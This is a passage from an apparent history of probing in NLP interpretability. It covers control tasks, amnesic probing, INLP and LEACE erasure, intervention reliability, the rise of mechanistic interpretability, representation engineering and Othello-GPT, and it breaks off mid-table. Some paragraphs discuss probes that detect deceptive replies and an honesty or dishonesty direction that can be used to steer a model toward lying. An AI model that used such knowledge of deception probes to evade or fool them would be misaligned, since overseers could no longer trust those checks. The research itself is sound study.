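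In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reached a similar position by limiting the probe instead of the data. They measured usable information, which has the same formula as mutual information except that the remaining uncertainty is the lowest loss any probe in a chosen family can achieve. Pimentel and Cotterell proved that their own measure approaches usable information as the amount of data grows, under certain conditions.

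Hewitt and colleagues also returned to the ELMo layers. They gave one probe both a word's context-free vector and the activations from a layer, gave another probe the context-free vector and a row of zeros, and subtracted the second score from the first. This credits the layer only with what the word vector lacks. When they instead subtracted the score for word vectors alone from the score for each layer, the first layer scored 0.20 bits on parts of speech and the second scored 0.16. With the new method, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20. Word identity therefore explained roughly half of the first layer's lead, which confirmed the confounder that selectivity had revealed. But the first layer still scored higher, so the reversed ranking that selectivity had produced did not hold up.

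The dispute settled that accuracy alone is not enough, and that "how much information is there" is the wrong question to ask of a probe. It left open how complex a probe should be. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoided naming a correct family of probes, and treated the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Someone who uses a linear probe assumes that the network encodes the property linearly, so a poor score may only mean that this assumption was wrong.

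Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. The method works because a word such as "run" has the same random tag in the test data as in training. Sentences rarely repeat, so if each had its own random label, no probe could use the labels it had memorised to predict those of new sentences. Every probe would score at chance on the control task, and selectivity would add no information to accuracy. Researchers could instead measure how many random labels a probe can reproduce on its training data, but this would show only how much the probe can memorise, not whether memorising helps it with new sentences.

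This matters for probes that detect whether a statement is true or a reply is deceptive, because they classify whole texts. A researcher could assign random labels to a feature that recurs across texts, such as topic or template, but would first have to guess which feature the probe might be using as a shortcut.

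## Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds, 2018–2024

Even if a probe learned nothing by itself, its success would not show that the network uses the property it finds. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, were among the first to test this by using a probe to edit the activations. They studied how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. This is hard when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door".

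They trained probes to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural from the LSTM's activations at each word. A probe on the second layer's memory cell was right 91% of the time on sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 65% of the time on sentences where it preferred the wrong one. The gap was already present at the subject, before the LSTM had read the distracting noun.

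They therefore made their edit just after the subject. They paused the LSTM, had the probe predict the verb's number, and measured the error *E* against the correct answer. Then they moved the activations *h* a small step in the direction that reduced the error:

*h*′ = *h* − η ∂*E*/∂*h*

with η set to 0.5. The LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests", with log-probabilities of −5.70 and −5.75. After the edit they were −6.44 and −5.69, while the scores of the other words barely moved. Over a standard set of test sentences, the share with the correct verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences with the same structure, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

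Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find "features that are actually used by the LSTM". If the probe had relied on an accidental pattern, edits along its gradient should not have helped the LSTM with the verb. However, they did not report the effect of equally large edits in random directions, and they had picked a property that the LSTM needs for its task. Another 2018 study, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, found that in Basque, probes could recover much of the information needed to choose a suffix even when the network chose the wrong one.

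### Probing for a property that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 sentence pairs in a standard training set, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

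They then probed all the networks on sentences from Conneau and colleagues' benchmark. For an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe got the tense right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. For subject number the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%, and for object number 75.5% and 76.1%. Guessing would give 50%. Across four types of network and three properties, the probe's accuracy never differed by more than 2.6 points between the two kinds of training.

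Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues instead started the averaging LSTM with random vectors and trained it on all the pairs, its tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors, past-tense and ordinary training again gave almost the same scores, 63.1% and 63.8%.

The past-tense set probably included some sentences in other tenses, because the researchers sorted sentences with a parser and a few rules that agreed with the benchmark's tense labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network received pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and had to determine whether both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller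 LSTMs retained less information about it. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs had also retained the identity of nearby words, so a network may keep information simply because nothing in training removes it.

These experiments show that a probe can score highly on a property the task does not require. Nobody edited the activations, so the experiments cannot rule out that the network uses the property.

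### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from the model's activations. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once parts of speech can no longer be recovered from its activations.

To delete a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). The first step is to train a linear probe. If there are two labels, the probe has one vector of weights, *w*, and its answer depends on the activations only through the weighted sum *w*·*h*. The second step subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

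*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

For example, if *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), the weighted sum is 2 and *h*′ is (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum for *h*′ is zero, as it will be for every other word, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. With more labels, the weights form a matrix *W* with one row per label, and the projection becomes

*P* = *I* − *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁺*W*

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists for any matrix.

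One round of projection is rarely enough, because several directions may each carry part of the information. The researcher trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects out its directions too, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe's accuracy came within one point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the projected activations to the layer of BERT that predicts words.

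"Amnesic Probing," by Elazar et al., added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large edit may do harm. The second gives the deleted labels back as extra inputs and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. The paper calls this second control a test of selectivity, meaning that the removal spares other properties. Hewitt and Liang's measure, also called selectivity, is unrelated.

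BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal, a high figure because the input included the word to be predicted. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, in percentages except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
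| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence is clearest for coarse parts of speech. Removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than five. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict content words where grammatical ones belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

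Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe found the starts of phrases far more accurately than chance, but deleting this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in the last one. When they hid the word and removed the boundaries from earlier layers, prediction worsened most in the middle of the network, though only slightly.

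They also concluded that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but the table does not support this. BERT's activations at each word have 768 dimensions, and INLP removed 738 of them. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When BERT could not see the word, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7%.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property it detects. The two can differ because accuracy depends on how well some directions separate the labels, whereas damage depends on how much the rest of the network relies on those directions. But raw accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because it includes what a probe could score by always guessing the most common label. For names, that baseline is 86.1%, and the probe scores 93.5%. Subtracting the baseline from each probe's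 accuracy raises the rank correlation with damage to 0.77. Neither correlation is strong evidence, though, because there are only six properties and the number of directions removed varies widely. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a decodable property can go unused.

INLP also removes only the information a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues used it to remove coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had recovered most of that information from what was left.

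### Does ease of extraction predict behaviour?

A result from the following year, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), seems to conflict with amnesic probing. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. But after further training on natural language inference, BERT tends to predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words are the same. To explain this, Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model learns to use whichever feature is easier to extract, unless its training data contain enough evidence against it.

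They built 20 small training sets for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each, a shortcut gave the same answers as the real rule. For example, the noun just before the verb might be singular in every grammatical sentence. They then replaced between 0 and 50% of the examples with sentences on which the shortcut fails, and recorded the smallest share that made the model follow the rule almost perfectly. They measured how easily the rule could be extracted, relative to the shortcut, by dividing the shortcut's description length by the rule's, both computed with Voita and Titov's online code.

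The easier the rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, and −0.50 for GPT-2.

This finding is compatible with the amnesic results because it concerns which features a network will adopt in further training, not which ones it already uses. Lovering and colleagues also let the whole network adjust while they measured description length, whereas ordinary probing freezes it. They were therefore measuring how quickly a network learns to detect a feature, which makes it less surprising that their measure predicts what the network learns in practice. They cautioned that they had not shown that ease of extraction causes the behaviour.

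Later findings are mixed. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document search, cites work from 2022 in which how easily gender could be extracted from a language model predicted how biased the model was on two tasks. But *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods for stopping models from relying on shortcuts made those shortcuts easier to extract. A researcher who judged those models by their probe scores would have thought they had become more biased.

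### Removing the wrong thing

INLP deletes whatever directions its probes have learned, so if a probe learns the wrong direction, INLP deletes the wrong one. Researchers already knew that a probe will use a correlated feature if doing so makes it more accurate. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe may do this even when it could predict the property perfectly without the correlated feature.

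To see why, suppose a network represents each person with two numbers, one for gender and one for profession, and that four people have the values (1, 1), (3, −1), (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first number gives the gender without error. But a support vector machine, the kind of linear probe that Elazar and colleagues used, finds the boundary that is farthest from the nearest points. A boundary based on the first number alone is only 1 unit from two of the people. One based on the sum of the two numbers is 1.41 units from all four, so the probe learns the sum.

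Projecting out that direction turns the four people into (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). This erases the profession of two people and leaves the gender of the other two readable. A classifier that used only the profession number can no longer classify half of the people, and researchers using amnesic probing would take this as evidence that it had used gender. A second round of INLP would reduce all four to (0, 0).

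Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Much as Ravichander and colleagues had done, they trained classifiers on examples in which a concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Removing the concept with INLP should not have changed their accuracy. In natural language inference, words like "never" and "nobody" often go with contradictions. When the training data for INLP contained that correlation, removing negation eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

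Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy. When accuracy first fell on an artificial dataset, altering the concept in the text changed the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. The comparison with random directions would not reveal these errors either, because random directions are unlikely to align with the correlated feature.

### Erasing linear information in one step

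INLP needs many rounds because each probe finds only some of the relevant directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with removing a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of two groups. Removing that direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less.

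Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations if and only if every class has the same average activations. This holds for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output for that class's average activations. With a convex loss, replacing varied outputs with their average never increases the loss. So if all the classes have the same average activations, the classifier cannot beat one that gives the same output every time.

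The theorem leaves a choice of edits that make the averages equal, and Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*x*])

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activations. In the example with four people, the average profession number is zero for both genders, so LEACE would remove gender and leave every profession number unchanged.

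Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, comparing two methods of erasing the tags, INLP and LEACE. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a linear probe could still predict tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect for visible words.

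Because LEACE makes small edits, Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer at once. Removing part-of-speech information this way from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An earlier one-step method raised the loss to 3.24, and they noted that using it alone would have led them to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech. LEACE may overestimate this as well. In Pythia 12B, the largest model they tested from another family, it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that comes from predicting words by their frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do no worse than 2.66.

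The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and later layers of a network are nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may have an informative AUROC even when positive and negative examples have the same average score. Suppose that nine in ten positive examples score 1, the tenth scores −9, and all the negative examples score 0. Both averages are zero, but a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9.

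LEACE also cannot distinguish differences that belong to the property from other differences between the classes. If women and men in the data differed in their average profession number, LEACE would remove that difference too. A later method, SPLINCE, preserves the link between the activations and the label for the main task, but the researcher must specify that label in advance.

### Deleting a property or reversing it

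Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the two ways an edit can fail, which are leaving some of the target property behind and damaging other properties. They used BERT and sentences with a hidden verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to alter how BERT represented the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), but not that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

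Canby and colleagues trained a second set of probes on separate data, in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent, and used them to inspect the edited activations. Completeness is 1 if the probe for the subject gives the intended result, which is equal probabilities for singular and plural after a deletion and a probability of 1 for the opposite number after a reversal. Selectivity, which here means leaving other properties unchanged, is 1 if the probe for the other noun gives the same result as before the edit. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is low if either score is low, so an edit that did nothing would have high selectivity but low reliability.

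These are the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Sparing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the activations to the other side of the classifiers' boundary, whereas INLP removes the information along the directions they find. BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. This is strong evidence that BERT's prediction layer uses the subject's grammatical number. INLP would have shown a weaker effect, even though it found the same directions.

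Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion fails because it creates activations that BERT does not normally produce. Changing "boy" to "boys" reverses the number, but no English noun lacks number. They acknowledge that this affects their measurements too. The probes used to evaluate the edits were not trained on such activations, so a low completeness score may partly reflect probe error. More generally, they use probes to check interventions, although researchers had turned to interventions because they distrusted probes.

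AlterRep was the most reliable method in the last three layers, while nonlinear methods that follow a probe's gradient, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done, were the most reliable in the first nine. Stronger settings made most edits more complete but did more damage to information about the other noun's grammatical number. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that when a powerful edit changes a model's behaviour, it is therefore hard to tell whether the target property or the collateral damage was responsible.

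### What an intervention adds

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, express what an intervention measures as an indirect effect. Let *m* be some measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct verb, and let *v*′ be the value that the researcher puts in place of the normal activation *v*. Then

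effect = *m*(normal run) − *m*(run with *v* replaced by *v*′)

The effect depends on the choice of *v*′. Setting it to zero, an average over many inputs or the value from another sentence can give different answers about the same activation. The researcher also assumes that the edit changes the intended property and little else. If it changes more than that, a large effect may be a false positive, as with Kumar and colleagues' classifiers. A small effect is also ambiguous, because the edit may have left part of the property in place, later layers may have restored it, or the edit may have come after the network finished using the property.

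Edits made without probes can have these problems too. Mueller and colleagues write that researchers studying internal mechanisms seldom measure whether the components they identify explain only the behaviour of interest. Taking *v*′ from a real sentence at least avoids making a network process a noun that is neither singular nor plural. Two later methods, subspace patching and alignment search, replace only part of an activation vector with values from a real sentence, but the researcher still has to find the right part to replace.

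## What changed in NLP, and how a second community formed, 2020–2024

By 2021, researchers had proposed more checks on probes than anyone could run in one study. To help NLP researchers choose among them, Belinkov advised in his review of the method that they first state their network, property, labels and probe, and then set a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound might come from a random network, and the upper bound from human accuracy or a system designed only to predict the property.

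The other checks depend on the claim. Researchers who say that a property is easy to extract should measure the probe's complexity, for example through description length. Those who introduce a new kind of probe should report how its accuracy trades off against its complexity, and those who say that the network uses a property should intervene on that property.

Belinkov also recommended control tasks for properties of words and control datasets for properties of sentences. A control dataset is a training set in which the property never varies, such as Ravichander and colleagues' past-tense sentences. The researcher has to train the network on this dataset. That is practical for a small LSTM, but hardly anyone can retrain a large language model to check a probe.

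Belinkov suggested avoiding trained probes where possible. Some researchers had inferred the grammatical structure of sentences directly from a network's attention weights, which determine how much each word's activations draw on those of the other words. This method has no weights of its own that could memorise labels.

He did not expect every study to run every check. This was reasonable, since a control task cannot show that a network uses a property, and showing that a property is decodable does not require an intervention. But it left the field with a list of options and no minimum standard for reviewers to enforce.

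### Teaching, software and ordinary studies

Students in a 2022 Stanford University course on natural language understanding learned both of the main critiques of probing. In a course handout, *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts warned that a powerful probe may itself store the information, and explained how to build control tasks and calculate selectivity.

He then used a tiny network to show why probes cannot reveal what a network uses. The network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Its hidden layer has three units, which compute *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*. The output copies the second unit, so changing the first or third has no effect on it. Someone who probes only the first and third units will find *x* + *y* in one and *z* in the other, and may wrongly conclude that the network adds *x* and *y* first and *z* afterwards.

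This is good evidence that the critiques had become standard teaching on that course, but weak evidence about the rest of the field. Hewitt and Liang had developed control tasks at Stanford.

In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) tried to make the checks easier to run. Their toolkit, Probe-Ably, trains probes of varying complexity and plots both accuracy and selectivity. This saves a lot of work, because comparing 12 layers of a network on one task, with two kinds of probe and 50 settings for each, takes 1,200 probes, and the control task requires another 1,200.

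The Probe-Ably toolkit's default control differs from Hewitt and Liang's. They gave each word type a random label, whereas Probe-Ably gives each example a random label unless the user supplies a control task. As with the shuffled labels in *Pareto Probing*, memorising these random labels does not help a probe with new examples, so every accurate probe will appear selective under the default control. Ferreira and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's version in their own demonstration, on parts of speech in BERT.

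Control tasks also appeared in studies that were not about probing methods. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) studied whether language models represent related categories, such as verbs and auxiliary verbs, in overlapping ways. Their MLP probe tagged 96% of words correctly with the real parts of speech and 63% with random tags, so its selectivity was 33. They considered this in line with probes other researchers had accepted.

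This selectivity is well above the 4.5 that Hewitt and Liang reported for a large MLP, but the two figures are hard to compare. Starace and colleagues used a different network and corpus, and 17 tags instead of 45. They also trained the probe on the random tags for only as many steps as it had taken to learn the real ones. Random tags are harder to learn, so longer training would probably have raised the control score and lowered the selectivity.

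To test whether two categories overlap, the researchers subtracted the average activations of one category from the activations of words in the other, then ran the probe again. Subtracting the average for auxiliaries reduced the probe's accuracy on verbs by 53%, while subtracting the average for verbs reduced its accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%. Subtracting random vectors made little difference. Amnesic probing makes a similar comparison, but measures the effect on the language model's predictions rather than on the probe's accuracy. The study addressed the concern that a probe might memorise its task, but did not establish whether the model uses the information that the categories share.

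### The turn towards interventions

Other NLP researchers moved from probing to interventions. Besides amnesic probing, Belinkov described a 2021 method by Feder and colleagues that trains a network to lose one property while using a second classifier to preserve another. This method addresses the unintended damage to other properties that later concerned Canby and colleagues, but it changes the network under study.

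In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The method does not require a probe. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups first applied it to neural networks in 2020, one led by Jesse Vig and the other by Atticus Geiger.

Interpretability became one of the largest areas of NLP. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, a faster increase than in any other topic they compared.

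Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, most of whom did not work on interpretability, and 133 said such work was important. When asked what it lacked, a quarter of those who answered mentioned the big picture or a unified understanding, and a tenth mentioned agreement on reliable methods. In response, Mosbach and colleagues called for standardised, robust methods and for causal evidence instead of correlations. Belinkov had recommended much the same three years earlier.

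Probing still influenced research. Respondents also named papers that had influenced their own work, and 29 papers came up more than once. Of these, 24% featured probing, and about the same share proposed new interpretability methods, including interventions.

Mosbach and colleagues measured how much interpretability research influenced the rest of NLP. They did not count how many probing papers ran a control task or a random-network baseline, so the growth from 90 papers to 160 does not show whether probing became more careful. They also left out BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, and the online forums where a second group of researchers was publishing.

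### The mechanistic interpretability community

This second group began by studying image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who used it in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, most interpretability research in computer vision relied on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. Researchers had grown sceptical of these maps, and Olah wanted a name to set his approach apart. He and his colleagues studied circuits, groups of connected components that together perform a task, and later compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

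In 2021, after some of them had moved to the AI company Anthropic, they began studying language models. One of their best-known findings explains how a model continues a repeated pattern such as "ABABA". Some components locate an earlier "A", and others use what came after it, so the model predicts "B".

Circuit analysis had been new to computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued the work of NLP researchers, who had spent years studying attention, individual neurons and probes, often with interventions. The newcomers differed from these researchers mainly in their background. Many joined from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it would reduce the danger.

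Until mid-2023, researchers in the second community shared most of their work on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed, and its members may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

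The newcomers' popular guides and tutorials often covered language-model research only from 2021 or 2022 onward. Anyone who read only these guides could easily have missed the dispute over probe capacity, most of which took place in 2019 and 2020. They would still have learned about interventions, because circuit researchers relied on them, but not necessarily where the methods came from. For example, a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the community, credited activation patching to a paper from that year.

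Saphra co-wrote *Pareto Probing*, so she is not a neutral historian. But she and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity, and note that the newcomers' claims about attention had causal support more often than earlier claims did. They are more critical of the newcomers' linear probes and sparse autoencoders (networks trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). In their view, many of the old objections to probing apply to both methods, including the lack of causal evidence.

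### Complaints about reinvention

In 2023, as the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers started to complain on social media. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov praised the importance of a paper on representation engineering, a method for reading and steering language models, but regretted that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

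The newcomers faced similar criticism. Early in 2023, an interpretability researcher in the AI safety community argued on LessWrong that its members kept reinventing or renaming ideas from elsewhere, and had often advised junior colleagues to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. The critic's longest example concerned networks that mix several concepts in the same neurons. The safety community called this "polysemanticity" or "superposition", but other machine learning researchers had studied much the same problem as "entanglement" since 2012. The critic also mentioned a new method for detecting false statements without labels. Its developers called it a probe but did not discuss the literature on probing.

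Several readers agreed. Others replied that groups often study the same thing under different names and can benefit from their different perspectives. One argued that anyone who alleges reinvention should cite an older paper that makes the same points and reports similar experiments. The critic maintained that the isolation had caused confusion and redundant work, and that the community had overlooked useful methods.

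Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations that should not matter if the explanation is right. When a reader pointed out that the developers' post did not cite closely related work by Geiger and colleagues, the developers replied that they knew this work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. A missing citation is therefore unreliable evidence that researchers did not know about earlier work. For the critiques of probing, it matters more whether the newcomers ran the checks.

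Relations later improved. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and the newcomers invited established NLP researchers to speak at their own meetings. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that the clash "ultimately spurred a productive dialogue" and that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method. Their account draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), who were more cautious and wrote that the newcomers were submitting more papers to general machine learning conferences, but not to the specialised NLP venues that shared their aims.

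The complaints also continued. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse about sparse autoencoders, Potts mocks researchers for forgetting SPINE, an earlier NLP method for making word vectors sparse, and predicts that causal methods will win.

### Did representation engineering add anything to probing?

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues looked for directions in a language model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then used those directions to change the model's behaviour.

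To find a direction for a concept such as utility (how desirable a situation is), they insert many short scenarios into a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of utility in each. They store the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word), pair up the scenarios, and subtract one scenario's activations from the other's in each pair. Principal component analysis then finds the direction *v* along which these differences vary most. The score for a new text with activations *h* is *v*·*h*. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

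The method of Zou and colleagues computes a weighted sum of activations, exactly as a linear probe does. They acknowledge this, and list ordinary linear probing as another way to find the direction. They see two advantages in their own method. It uses a prompt, without which accuracy on utility fell sharply, and it doesn't need labels to find the direction. They also argue that ordinary probes are poor at controlling a model.

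They tested this last claim on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a language model from Meta. They used several methods to find directions for utility, then compared the directions on three tests. The first measured how accurately a direction distinguished more desirable scenarios from less desirable ones. In the second, the model completed 250 unfinished scenarios twice, once with the direction added to its activations and once with it subtracted, and a sentiment classifier judged whether adding the direction had produced the more positive text. In the third, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

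Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, was the most accurate on the first test, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed the model's output. The difference between the two classes' average activations did best across the three tests, and principal component analysis also had a clear effect in all three.

Despite the gaps in their citations, Zou and colleagues had run the kind of test that critics of probing had been asking for. They wrote that reading methods "only provide evidence of a correlation", and proposed further experiments to establish cause. One was to remove a concept and then restore it, much as in amnesic probing. In practice, they mostly tested accuracy and the effects of adding or subtracting a direction. Their framework has no check on what a probe could learn by itself, although memorising is a smaller risk for a method that finds a single direction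 without labels.

The result also supports Belinkov's complaint, because the most successful direction was already familiar in NLP from work on hiding gender from linear classifiers.

This direction is also what logistic regression finds under a strong enough penalty on large weights. Before training, all the weights are zero and the probe gives every example a probability of ½. Suppose there are *n* examples, half in each class, with average activations μ₀ and μ₁. The gradient of the loss is then

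−(*n*/4)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so the first training step moves the weights along the difference between the averages. A strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, and they never turn far from that direction. In effect, the experiment compared two linear probes, and the more restricted one was less accurate but had more influence on the model's behaviour. This fits the old argument for simple probes, though it comes from one concept in one model.

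Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the method's value in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, a response to a popular blogger's enthusiastic account. He argued that the paper showed little benefit over linear probes, "an extremely well known method", and that logistic regression had detected concepts just as well. A direction that can steer a model might also be a better detector on new kinds of text, but he said the paper had not demonstrated this. He also didn't think that avoiding labels saved much work, since someone still has to build a dataset in which the examples differ mainly in the chosen concept. He added that researchers who care about steering for its own sake should compare it with ordinary further training.

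Greenblatt credited the paper with a clear framework and with combining detection and steering so that each could help validate the other. But a direction that works for one may be far from the best choice for the other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B chose the right answer 35.9% of the time without steering. Adding the fixed direction for honesty raised this to 42.4%. Zou and colleagues reached 54.0% by calculating a new vector for each question from the difference between the model's activations when it was asked for a truthful answer and when it was asked for an untruthful one.

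Greenblatt also pointed out that detection and steering may involve different properties. A direction for dishonesty might represent whether the text so far contains a lie. Steering the model along it could then make the model continue as if it had already lied, much as it might after a prompt full of lies. The model would lie more often, so the intervention would seem to work, even though the direction didn't represent whether the model was about to lie.

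## Probes for world models and for truth, 2022–2024

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), one of the best-known probing studies of the period, is an exception to Belinkov's complaint that newcomers ignored earlier work. It cited his review, included a random-network baseline and followed his advice to intervene. Li, Hopkins and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that only learns to continue sequences picks up a long list of correlations or builds a model of the process behind the sequences. They used the board game Othello because a short program can work out the true state of the board after any series of moves.

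### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour, so a square can change colour many times in a game. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. Nothing in its training data described the board, the colours or the rules. Its top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy made illegal choices just 0.02% of the time after training without any games that open on square C5, which make up a quarter of the tree of possible games.

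They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer, in percent:

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
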